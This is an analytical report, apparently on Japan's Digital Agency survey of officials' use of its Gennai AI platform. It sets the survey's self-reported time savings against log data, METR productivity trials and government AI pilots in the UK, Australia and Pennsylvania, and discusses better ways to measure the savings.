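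### How often they use it

| Use of Gennai | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every day | 669 | 10.4% |
| Three or four times a week | 711 | 11.0% |
| Once or twice a week | 1,698 | 26.4% |
| Hardly ever | 1,687 | 26.2% |
| Registered but never used it | 325 | 5.0% |
| Not registered | 1,349 | 21.0% |

The government's AI Basic Plan calls for AI to become an everyday tool for officials. Gennai is that for about a tenth of respondents. Lack of registration is only part of the reason, since about 40% of the 5,090 respondents who had registered hardly used the platform or had never opened it.

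Nihon Jiji Shimbun does not break these figures down by rank or type of office. They therefore do not show whether the people who hardly use Gennai are mostly in regional offices, where it may suit the work less, or are spread evenly across the government.

### A test of self-selection from 2025

The Digital Agency's own 2025 usage report is the best evidence of how far such a survey can mislead, because it drew on both computer logs and a survey of the same workforce of about 1,200 people.

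In the logs for May to July 2025, about 350 employees, or 29% of the workforce, entered at least one request in an average week. The agency surveyed its staff between 31 July and 5 August and received 110 answers. Of these respondents, 73% said they used Gennai regularly: 31 every day and 49 several times a week. The survey therefore overstated regular use by a factor of about two and a half.

Some respondents may have exaggerated how often they used the platform, but most of the gap probably arises because frequent users were more likely to reply. If the 80 frequent users described their use accurately, about 23% of the people active in a typical week answered the survey, compared with fewer than 4% of everyone else. The same survey found that 79% of respondents thought Gennai made their work more efficient, but those respondents must have come disproportionately from people who liked the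 tool enough to keep using it.

If the October survey had the same bias, with weekly users about six and a half times as likely as other staff to respond, the true share of weekly users would be about 12%, not 48%, and the average saving across all staff would be about 14 minutes a week, not 53. The bias was probably smaller. More than half of the 2026 respondents rarely or never used Gennai, whereas only about a quarter of the 2025 respondents used it less than several times a week, so the agency seems to have reached more people who were not enthusiasts. The 48% figure is still more likely to be too high than too low.

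Logs from 2026 would settle this question. The agency's August slides include a chart of use by rank up to August 2026, but the chart covers only the agency's own staff. The agency keeps the logs from the rest of the government private.

### What the logs recorded

Each of the 65,000 or so uses in those three months was a single request, so someone who asks a question and then two follow-ups counts three times. The average of about 70 per user hides a wide spread:

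| Uses from May to July 2025 | Employees |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 178 |
| 5 to 9 | 126 |
| 10 to 29 | 232 |
| 30 to 99 | 224 |
| 100 or more | 184 |

Even if everyone in the first four groups had been at the top of their range, they would have made fewer than 31,000 requests between them. The 184 heaviest users must therefore have made more than half of all requests. The agency described use as polarised, with many people relying on Gennai and many others giving up after a few attempts.

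Employees also made fewer requests each as time went on. In the week of 26 May, 350 employees made 6,907 requests, or about 20 each. In the week of 14 July, 383 employees made 4,637, or about 12 each. The novelty may have worn off, or employees may have learned to write better requests and so needed fewer of them. The agency mentions growing skill as a possible influence, along with staff transfers, changes to the screens and busy periods such as sessions of the Diet.

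Junior staff and specialists recruited from the private sector tended to use Gennai heavily, while half of the division directors did not use it once. Directors may have needed it less because they mostly review other people's drafts. But a director who has never tried Gennai will find it harder to judge which tasks suit it or to notice when a subordinate has relied on it too much.

The Digital Agency was an unusually favourable place to start. It is responsible for promoting AI in government, and it employs digital specialists who write software, several of whom praised Gennai for explaining error messages and producing sample code. Few officials in a regional office do such work. The low usage figures are therefore more informative than the high ones. If a fifth of the people who tried Gennai at the agency used it fewer than five times, other ministries should expect at least as large a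 share of their staff who try it to use it as little.

### Why half of the respondents rarely or never use it

The agency asked the 3,361 respondents who were not weekly users for their reasons, and they could choose more than one.

| Reason | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Do not know how to use it | 1,166 | 35% |
| Regularly use another AI service | 994 | 30% |
| See no need for Gennai in their work | 925 | 28% |
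| Have a job that does not call for AI, or are not in a position to use it | 547 | 16% |
| Have no Gennai account | 271 | 8% |
| Superiors or organisation do not recommend it | 53 | 2% |

The most common reason for not using Gennai, "I don't know how to use it", may be harder to fix than it looks because it can mean several things. Staff need little training to type a question into a chat window, but they need more to know which parts of their job to hand over and how to explain them. One of the agency's own employees wrote in 2025 that there might be better ways to use Gennai in their job, but that they didn't know of any, and asked for a collection of examples. Another said that finding the right application took so much trial and error that people decided it was quicker to do the work themselves and gave up.

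Between 925 and 1,472 other non-users said that they saw no need for Gennai or that their job did not call for AI. The exact number depends on how many people gave both answers. Some are surely right, since an official who spends the day inspecting sites or serving people at a counter may have little to draft or summarise. Others may not have seen a good example from their own field. The survey cannot separate these two groups.

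Only 53 people said that Gennai lacked support from superiors, so hostile managers do not seem to be the main obstacle. Indifferent managers may matter more, but they are harder to detect with this question.

The 994 people who regularly use another AI service have already adopted AI, and together with the 3,078 weekly Gennai users they make up at least 63% of respondents. Persuading the 994 to switch to Gennai would improve its usage figures, and might save money if their ministries could then cancel another contract, but it would not necessarily save them any time.

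### The other AI services in the ministries

Most officials could use some form of AI before Gennai reached them. Ministries report their generative AI systems to a government advisory board on advanced AI, whose secretariat publishes summaries. The first reports covered 188 systems for staff. The number had risen to 295 by the end of September 2025, according to *2025年度第2回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026). The summary for the end of December lists 306 systems, 275 of them in use.

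Most of the 306 systems were small and simple. Of these, 205 served a single section or a smaller group, and only 37 served a whole ministry. In 217 cases, staff just typed in a request or uploaded a file, as they would with an ordinary chatbot. Another 46 could look things up in a ministry's own data. Some products may be counted more than once, since two sections that use the same chatbot may each report it.

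The 994 respondents chose an answer that covers any AI service other than Gennai, and the summaries do not name the products. They may have used a ministry-wide chatbot, a tool for one section or a commercial service. Some may even have used a service that their ministry had not approved.

Gennai accepts class 2 information, which covers many unpublished drafts, whereas 225 of the 306 systems handled only class 1. Many people still preferred something else, which suggests that habit or quality matters more to them than this advantage, or that they rarely need to enter anything confidential.

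In 2025, several of the agency's employees complained that Gennai's models were dated and compared them unfavourably with the AI they used outside work. At the time they could choose from Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Lite. The August slides show that much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were available a year later, so officials who tried Gennai early and gave up may have an outdated view of it.

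Some ministries had set goals for their own systems that were too specific to test with a survey of users. The plan for one system was to check in December 2025 whether drafting time, review time and the rate at which reviewers sent documents back had each fallen by 30%. All three could be measured from records. The December summary gives examples of goals but no results.

### What weekly users complain about

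The agency also asked the 3,078 weekly users about problems they had encountered, again allowing several answers.

| Problem | Weekly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No particular problem or complaint | 1,136 | 37% |
| Answers that were inaccurate or unreliable | 949 | 31% |
| Output that took effort to correct or rework | 627 | 20% |
| Not knowing how to use it or write a request | 478 | 16% |
| Slow responses or errors | 428 | 14% |
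| Uncertainty about what they may enter | 304 | 10% |

The low number of complaints about accuracy may be a good result for Gennai, but it could also mean that users missed errors. Language models make mistakes often enough that most people who use one every week for three months should encounter some. Officials who only ask for emails to be reworded might not encounter any, or might not care. Those who ask about laws or past policy and never see an unreliable answer may not be checking closely enough.

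In comments from 2025, employees described meeting minutes with almost no content, programming functions that did not exist, false answers presented as fact and long English documents that Gennai translated only in part. Several wanted to know which sources an answer came from. The agency has since changed the models and many of the applications, but inaccuracy was still the most common complaint in the 2026 survey.

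The agency cannot resolve staff uncertainty about what they may enter into Gennai on its own, because each ministry sets its own rules within the class 2 limit. Officials can learn the principle from a general training course, but not whether a particular draft is allowed. Cautious officials may therefore use Gennai only for harmless tasks, which would waste its main advantage over a public chatbot.

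All these complaints come from people who kept using the platform. Anyone who left because of poor answers would be among the 3,361, but none of the reasons Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists for that group concerns quality. Some people who left over poor answers may have chosen "no need" or "another AI service" instead. The survey may therefore understate how many people found Gennai disappointing.

### The agency's response

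Some of the agency's plans closely match the complaints. Its new environment for AI agents lets users see the web addresses and files behind an answer, which should make errors quicker to find, though it will not make the answers more accurate. It also accepts PDF, Word and Excel files of up to several hundred megabytes each. In 2025, one employee had asked for a limit of 20 or 30 megabytes.

The agency plans basic training for people who rarely use Gennai or have not registered, and this is also what they asked for most. Regular users wanted collections of examples and guides to writing prompts. Gennai Library, which the agency intends to open by the end of March 2027, should help by letting staff share across ministries the procedures they have written for AI agents. The August slides outline 24 categories of procedures, from parliamentary business and subsidies to disaster planning. A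 procedure from someone in the same line of work may persuade a sceptical official more than a general course would.

The agency also wants to discourage staff from relying on AI too much. In its draft principles from August, it tells them to keep enough expertise to judge what AI produces and to remain able to do important work when AI is unavailable. It asks junior officials in particular to master the basic knowledge and skills of their jobs while using AI to learn faster. This could limit the time saved at first, since a beginner who works through a problem before asking Gennai will take longer than one who copies its answer. The agency also worries about a gap between people who use AI and people who do not, but some of those who finish fastest with AI may be learning less than their colleagues.

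The government expects senior officials, from the administrative vice-ministers at the top of the career service down, to set an example by using AI themselves and understanding its effects. The expectation appears in its guidelines on work-life balance in the civil service, which the same slides reproduce. Few directors at the Digital Agency used Gennai in 2025, so it would be worth publishing use by rank for every ministry.

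Training will help less for staff who use another service or have no suitable work. Trying to get everyone outside the 48% to use Gennai would be a mistake, and a target for weekly use could encourage staff to open it for tasks they can do faster without it.

### The second survey

The agency plans its next survey for around January 2027, mainly to see what has changed since it introduced AI agents. The agents' effect will be hard to isolate because ministries are getting them in stages, so some respondents will have had them for nearly three months and others for a few weeks or not at all.

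The first survey ran in August and September, while the second will also come at a different time of year, around the start of the ordinary Diet session, when many headquarters officials have more urgent work. They might use Gennai more, or be too busy to learn anything new. If participation is voluntary again, differences in who answers could also be mistaken for changes in how people work.

If training turns many non-users into occasional users, the average saving per weekly user could fall below 110 minutes even as the total time saved across the government rises, because most of the new users will probably save less than the enthusiasts who started early. To show whether this had happened, the agency would need to publish the number of weekly users from its logs alongside the average, and ideally follow the same people from one survey to the next.

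## How well can people judge the time AI saves them?

Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that the Digital Agency based its estimate of 110 minutes a week on how much time staff felt they had saved, not on work records.

To answer the survey's question about time carefully, an official has to recall which tasks they used Gennai for and how long those took, including the time spent writing requests and checking and correcting the output. They then have to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without Gennai, and subtract the actual time. Most people can roughly recall the actual time, but they have to guess the other figure because they didn't do those tasks without Gennai.

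The time saved is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. Suppose an official spends 8 hours on tasks with Gennai and guesses they would have taken 10 without it. The official reports a saving of 2 hours. If the tasks would really have taken 9 hours, the saving was 1 hour, so overestimating by about a tenth doubled the reported saving. If the official also forgot to count half an hour of checking in the 8 hours, the true saving was only 30 minutes.

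### Where the errors come from

The effort of using AI is easy to forget. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) draws on interviews with system administrators, the people who keep an organisation's computers running. They described writing and refining several prompts for a single task and then checking the result, but nobody counted this effort when judging productivity.

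The interviews also showed that participants had begun to judge even their manual work against the pace they reached with AI, which cut one task from a full day to between 15 and 30 minutes. An official used to Gennai may therefore overestimate the time saved, by remembering the old way as slower than it was, or underestimate it, by taking the new pace for granted and no longer noticing the saving.

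A different problem arises when people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an official spends an hour using Gennai to summarise three reports that would have taken six hours to read. They might report a saving of five hours. But if they would never have read the reports, the summaries added an hour to their week. The survey question, as reported, does not specify which comparison respondents should make.

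METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected this gap, because AI makes some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them. Two of the questions about value should have had roughly the same answer but did not, which suggests that people find such comparisons hard even when the questions are carefully worded.

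People may also think a task took less time because it felt easier. Quicker first drafts topped the list of benefits among Gennai's users, but fixing a draft can take as long as writing one would have. Someone else may also do some of the fixing. If a junior official sends up a draft in half the time and the assistant director needs an extra 20 minutes to correct it, the junior official will probably report the full saving.

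Respondents may also want to please whoever is asking. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked software engineers how long a one-day task would take them with AI. About 95% reported a gain in productivity, but the paper warns that such answers are prone to optimism and to social desirability bias, the tendency to say what seems expected. Japanese officials have at least as much reason to give the expected answer, because the prime minister and others in government are promoting Gennai, and the agency that built it also ran the survey.

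The pressure cannot have been overwhelming, since more than a third of weekly users said their time had hardly changed. But it may have led people who were hesitating between "about the same" and "1 to 3 hours less" to choose the more flattering answer.

### METR's trial of 2025

The best direct test of such judgements is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In it, researchers at METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

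Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They recorded the time they spent and usually their screens. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average time between the two groups of tasks should mostly reflect AI and not the difficulty of the work.

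| Who judged the effect of AI, or how | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Comparison of recorded times | 19% more |

The programmers believed that AI cut a 100-minute task to 80 minutes, but the recorded times imply that the task took 119 minutes with AI. They made this estimate after weeks of using the tools, and it had barely changed from their original forecast.

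The recorded times were also self-reports, but the programmers only had to write down how long each task took, not imagine how long it would have taken otherwise. They were fairly good at forecasting how long tasks would take, but misjudged how much difference AI made. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

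The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output.

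With only 16 people in the sample, the margin of error on the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%. The finding about perception is more reliable than the size of the slowdown, because even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers' average estimate would have been 22 percentage points too favourable.

The slowdown does not apply to all work with AI. These programmers knew their projects better than any AI system did, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which 96 engineers were given the same complex task. Those with AI took about 21% less time, though the margin of error was wide.

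### What the follow-up changed

AI coding tools improved quickly, so METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, including 10 from the first trial. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

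Both ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than these estimates. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

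The 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes how AI affects programmers. The follow-up did not overturn the finding that people misjudge the effect, and METR is still cautious about very high self-reported gains.

People do seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is one blogger's analysis of noisy data, but if the pattern holds, officials may be better at judging which tasks Gennai helps with than how many minutes it saves.

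Programmers in the second trial also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an agent ran. This matters for Gennai's new AI agents. If an agent spends 40 minutes preparing a report while an official answers email, the official may count the 40 minutes, the five minutes spent giving instructions, or something in between. The agency will need to specify in its January survey which to count.

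### From programmers to officials

Officials may well save more time than the programmers in the first trial. AI slowed those programmers more on the tasks they knew best, whereas Japanese officials change posts often and regularly have to learn an unfamiliar field. The models in Gennai in 2026 are also much better than those of early 2025. The size of the slowdown METR measured is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects work in ministries.

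The difficulty of judging the saving carries over better, because officials also have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's programmers misjudged the overall effect even though they had made a forecast for every task and recorded the time it took. The officials had less information, and had to sum up a typical week in their answer to one of 22 questions.

There is less direct evidence on office work. In *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), Dillon and colleagues followed office workers for six months and found that regular users of an AI assistant spent 31% less time on email each week. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Email suits this kind of study because software can record how long people spend on it without asking them. But the fall in email time shows a saving on only one activity, and it does not show whether the users could have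 estimated that saving themselves.

Two other estimates for ordinary workers also rely on self-reports. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* cites a 2024 Danish study of eleven occupations in which users reported saving an average of about 2.8% of their working time. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and found a 3.8% reduction in working time among people who had used AI for work in the previous week.

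The Korean survey had better questions than the Japanese one. Respondents first gave their actual weekly hours, leaving out breaks and idle time, and picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation. They then estimated how much AI had changed the time each task took, for example 30 minutes less per day on five days. This made recall easier, but respondents still had to imagine working without AI. About half of the Korean users reported little or no change, and a small group reported savings of more than 20%. Among Gennai's weekly users, about a third reported little or no change.

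Applied to the standard week of Japanese officials, these shares are easy to compare with the Gennai estimate:

| Survey | Saving among users | In a Japanese standard week |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2024 | 2.8% | 65 minutes |
| South Korea, 2025 | 3.8% | 88 minutes |
| Gennai, 2026 | 4.7% | 110 minutes |

The three groups do different jobs and used different tools, so the ranking means little. The Gennai figure is not hugely different from the other two, but this doesn't show that any of the three is right. All of them will be too high if people everywhere tend to overestimate the time they save for the same reasons.

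METR observes that surveys have generally reported larger gains from AI than experiments have. However, most of the experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, so better tools could explain part of the gap. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own trial of 16 programmers, that had collected both survey answers and measured results from the same people on the same question. This is too little evidence to say how far off officials' estimates are, or to rule out that some groups underestimate the time they save.

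The 110 minutes therefore can't be soundly corrected by a fixed percentage. The figure seems more likely to be too high than too low, because forgotten checking time, extra tasks and a wish to please would all raise the answers. Savings that people no longer notice would lower them, but probably by less.

The agency's earlier work does not fill the gap. From December 2023 to March 2024, staff from central ministries and some municipalities tried text-based generative AI so the agency could see whether it made their work more efficient. An archived summary of the Digital Agency's announcement says the trial confirmed AI was effective for certain uses, but doesn't say whether anyone timed the tasks or the agency only asked staff for their views. The models used then are also far behind those in Gennai now.

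### Ways to measure the saving

GovTech Tokyo (GovTech東京), a foundation that supports digital work in Tokyo's public bodies, compared measurement options for local governments in *行政DXと自治体業務の効率化に向けた指標及びデータ活用スキーム研究* (2026). It warns that self-reports can run too high or too low and are poorly suited to continuous monitoring. Timing people directly is more precise, but it takes a lot of work and people may behave differently when watched.

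Its examples show how much the methods vary. Tsukuba City used a stopwatch to time how long it took to fill in application forms before and after introducing a system that completes them automatically, and found a saving of more than three minutes. Saitama City reported a much larger saving, saying AI could cut a property tax assessment job from 586 hours to 63, but that figure is much less certain because it was calculated rather than timed.

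Time diaries would suit a study of Gennai better than stopwatches. Officials would note what they were doing every half hour during a few sample weeks, some before they received the tool and some after. The earlier diaries would describe a week without AI, so nobody would have to imagine one. Work sampling, a lighter version, involves asking people at random moments what they are doing. If officials were drafting at 30% of those moments before Gennai and 26% afterwards, the difference would be about 93 minutes of a standard week.

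**System logs** require almost no effort from staff, but they miss work done on paper, by phone or in someone's head. They also record elapsed time more easily than effort, and a document that waits three days for approval has not taken three days of work. GovTech Tokyo says staff may see logging as surveillance, and recommends collecting as little data as possible, removing names and keeping the data out of personal evaluations.

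Counting output in the logs can also mislead. Contributors at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference depends on a line of code being as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, but they took longer to finish. A ministry that counted pages or memos could overestimate the benefit of AI in the same way.

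**Random assignment** would allow a fair comparison between working with and without Gennai. The agency could give a few hundred officials the same briefing to write, randomly choose who may use Gennai, time everyone, and have experienced officials grade the results without knowing who had used it. That would be quick and fairly cheap, though one set task can't represent a whole job. To cover ordinary work, the agency could instead choose at random who gets access first and compare their diaries with those of people still waiting.

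Such a trial need not be huge. Suppose that officials' weekly hours of document work have a standard deviation of five hours, meaning that people typically differ from the average by roughly that much. By a common rule of thumb, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of one hour a week. If the true saving were 110 minutes, about 120 in each group would be enough. The October survey had 6,439 respondents, but a larger sample does not correct an error that most respondents share.

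### How a staggered rollout would work

Ministries may find it impractical to give a tool to one official and withhold it from a colleague at the next desk. They can instead introduce it in some places before others, and use the places still waiting as a comparison.

Officials' workload depends on the season. When the Diet is sitting, many headquarters staff spend long hours preparing material for it. Someone who started using Gennai in a busy month and filled in the survey in a quiet one could easily credit the software with a drop in hours that was due to the season.

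In this invented example, staff at two ministries keep time diaries. Ministry A gets Gennai in July and Ministry B in October. The table shows the average hours per week that officials in each ministry spend on document work.

| Month | Ministry A | Ministry B |
|---|---|---|
| May: Diet sitting, neither has Gennai | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| August: Diet closed, only A has Gennai | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| November: Diet sitting, both have Gennai | 11.0 | 10.1 |

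Looking only at Ministry A, Gennai seems to have saved 2.5 hours between May and August. But Ministry B's hours fell by 1.5 over the same period without it. That is the best available estimate of the seasonal fall, so the saving from Gennai is:

(12.0 − 9.5) − (11.0 − 9.5) = 1.0 hour

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It doesn't matter that Ministry A started with more document work, because the calculation compares changes and not levels.

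The second stage provides a check on the first estimate. Between August and November, Ministry A's hours rose by 1.5 as the Diet returned, while Ministry B's rose by only 0.6 because it now had Gennai too. The difference, 0.9 hours, is close to the first estimate. It would be slightly too low if Ministry A's staff were still getting better at using the tool in the autumn.

The method assumes that without Gennai, hours in both ministries would have changed by the same amount. That would be wrong if, for example, only Ministry A had a major bill to prepare in May. The agency could reduce this risk by including many ministries, collecting several months of diaries beforehand to see whether their hours normally rise and fall together, and drawing lots to decide the order in which they get Gennai. It would also have to record which other AI tools people use. Most ministries already had some, so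 the comparison would show what Gennai adds to them, which a ministry needs to know before paying for it.

The real rollout is also staggered, but it started mainly with ministry headquarters, and a regional office is a poor comparison for a headquarters during a Diet session. Comparing regional offices that got access at different times would be fairer. There is probably no way to get a good baseline for staff who have used Gennai since May, because few would want to give it up for a month and their memories of working without it are fading.

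Gennai Kobo, the more powerful of the new agent tools, is a better opportunity for a fair comparison, because staff will have to qualify before they can use it. The agency could ask everyone who qualifies to keep a diary for two weeks, then let a randomly chosen half start immediately and the rest two months later.

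## What have trials in other governments found?

Several other governments have estimated how much time AI saves their staff. Converted to a weekly figure per user, their estimates range from about 50 minutes to more than 12 hours, so the 110 minutes reported for Gennai is towards the low end. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in whom each government asked and how it asked them.

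In Japan, Chiba and Shiga prefectures had also asked their staff to judge the benefit of generative AI, in surveys in 2023.

In 2024, Australia ran an early large trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. More than 2,000 people from over 50 agencies contributed to the evaluation, according to the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that almost two-thirds of the Treasury's users considered Copilot suitable for basic administrative work, but that it was of limited value for complex work. The Treasury blamed the product's limitations and the privacy and security restrictions on it. Models have improved too much since then for the trial to be a guide to Gennai.

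### 20,000 Copilot licences in the UK

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), by the UK's Government Digital Service, describes the trial most like the October survey. The service, roughly the UK's counterpart to the Digital Agency, tested Copilot with 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Towards the end it asked them how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with answers from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It took the middle of each range, as the Digital Agency did, and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The average saving was 26 minutes a day, or 130 minutes in a five-day week.

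About 17% of users noticed no clear time saving, while more than a third saved over half an hour a day. Policy teams, whose work is probably closest to that of a Tokyo ministry headquarters, struggled with how Copilot handled nuance and conflicting sources.

The service had no comparison group, and only 7,115 people answered. Its figure of 130 minutes a week is probably too high for all licence holders, because people who found Copilot useless had little reason to fill in the form. If the licence holders who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would be about 46 minutes, but that is too low because around 80% of licence holders were using Copilot at least once a month.

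Programmers in another UK trial reported saving much more time. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 departments and agencies used AI coding assistants from Microsoft and Google, and they reported saving an average of 56 minutes per working day (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*). The UK government's announcement, *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, connects the result with a search for £45 billion in savings from technology across the public sector. That target gives the government an obvious interest in reporting a large time saving.

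### A department that found no evidence of higher productivity

The UK's Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own share of the Copilot licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It had 1,000 licences for October to December 2024, and gave about 70% to volunteers and about 30% to randomly chosen staff.

Licence holders kept a diary for one week. For each task they did with Copilot, they noted how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. They also recorded whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If the answer to either question was no, the department counted the time spent as a loss. For example, if someone spent 20 minutes generating a picture for a slide that would otherwise have had none, the department would record a loss of 20 minutes, even if that person said Copilot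 had saved an hour of drawing.

This made a large difference for some tasks. The department gives its averages in hours; in minutes they are:

| Task | Saving as reported | After removing unused output and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 90 | 78 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 72 | 42 |
| Data analysis | 120 | 36 |
| Brainstorming | 126 | 30 |
| Editing documents | 102 | 24 |
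| Writing an email | 12 | 12 |
| Presentations | 48 | 0 |
| Generating images | 90 | −30 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −36 |

The department did not publish a weekly total, but one can be estimated by multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries. Across the 300 diaries the department analysed, the reported savings come to roughly four and a half hours per person per week. This falls to about two hours after the adjustments, which remove time saved on work that people threw away or would not otherwise have done.

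The adjusted figure is arguably a little harsh, since an extra task can be worth doing, but it is the right one for a question about time. The October survey, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports it, did not make this adjustment.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for the others, and were more accurate. They wrote emails 13 seconds faster. They finished a PowerPoint slide almost eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the non-users scored 5. In Excel they took about four and a half minutes longer and made more mistakes.

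The department concluded from this that bias had only a small effect on the diaries. That seems generous, because only two or three people did each version of a task, and the Excel result conflicted with the diaries, in which data analysis was among the biggest reported time savings.

The best-known finding is that the department "did not find robust evidence" that the time savings were improving productivity. It explained that it had collected little data on productivity because this was not a key aim of the evaluation. It had no measurements from before the trial, and it included non-users only in interviews and the observed tasks. It consulted six people without Copilot, who had noticed no improvement in colleagues who had it, but six people is very few, and a colleague may not notice that a report took an hour less.

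The department therefore did not show that productivity stayed the same, but it did give some reasons why time saved on a task might not lead to more work getting done. Some outputs were too poor to use, and having Copilot led people to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Some interviewees used the time they saved for more strategic work, and others used it for training or a lunchtime walk. Staff in legal and policy roles saw only minor benefits, because their work depends on context and exact wording.

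The diaries also provide rare evidence of who responds to such exercises. Volunteers were about twice as likely to return a diary as staff with randomly assigned licences, who held about 30% of the licences but wrote only 18% of the diaries. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups and did not weight its results, but with only about 54 diaries from the random group, it could easily have missed a difference.

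### Comparing users with non-users

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used a proper comparison group in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). From October 2024 to March 2025, it gave Copilot to 3,549 office staff who had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. It then surveyed 1,716 of them and 2,535 staff in similar grades and business areas who had no licence.

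When the department asked users how much time Copilot saved them, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Applying the Government Digital Service's method to these answers gives about 37 minutes a day, or 185 minutes a week. The department's headline figure of 19 minutes a day comes from comparing the two groups on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, and adjusting for differences in grade, job, age and other characteristics.

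The comparison's figure of 19 minutes is about half of what users claimed, but two problems make it less reliable than it appears.

The estimated time saving for Copilot users was 10 to 12 minutes, both without adjustments and after adjusting only for personal and job characteristics. It rose to 19 minutes when the department also adjusted for interest in AI. The department suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks to begin with. This is possible, but it asked about initial interest only after people had been using Copilot for months, which may have affected what they remembered. Interest also differed so much between the groups that there can't have been many keen non-users to compare with keen users.

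It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measures. The department's separate estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and average 19. They add up to 155 minutes a day, or almost 13 hours a week, which cannot be right if only 30% of users thought they saved more than one hour a day. The tasks may overlap, or people may have overstated the time they spend on each. The result is decent evidence that users spend less time on routine work than similar colleagues do, but only weak evidence of how much less.

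The department acknowledges most of these limits, namely the lack of random assignment, the lack of a baseline and the reliance on self-reports. Among users who saved time, 89% said they spent it on other work tasks.

### ChatGPT in two American states

Pennsylvania's trial had one of the largest reported time savings. For a year ending in March 2025, 175 volunteers from 14 state agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. In the exit survey, they estimated that they saved 95 minutes a day and spent 35 minutes a day using it, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025).

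According to Pennsylvania's press release, *Shapiro Administration’s Generative AI Pilot for State Workers*, the 95-minute saving applies to days on which people used ChatGPT. Multiplying it by five to get 475 minutes a week would overstate the saving for anyone who didn't use it every workday. Almost half of the participants (48%) were sporadic users with no regular task for it. Someone who used it twice a week would have saved 190 minutes, and someone who used it once would have saved 95, which is less than the average for Gennai's weekly users. If participants forgot to subtract the 35 minutes they spent using ChatGPT, the net saving was an hour per day of use.

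The state says the participants do not represent its workforce. They tended to have postgraduate degrees, and they had access to training from OpenAI and weekly help sessions. Even so, they expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average and reported using it for half as many. One participant found that it repeatedly cited cases that did not exist when asked about legal precedents.

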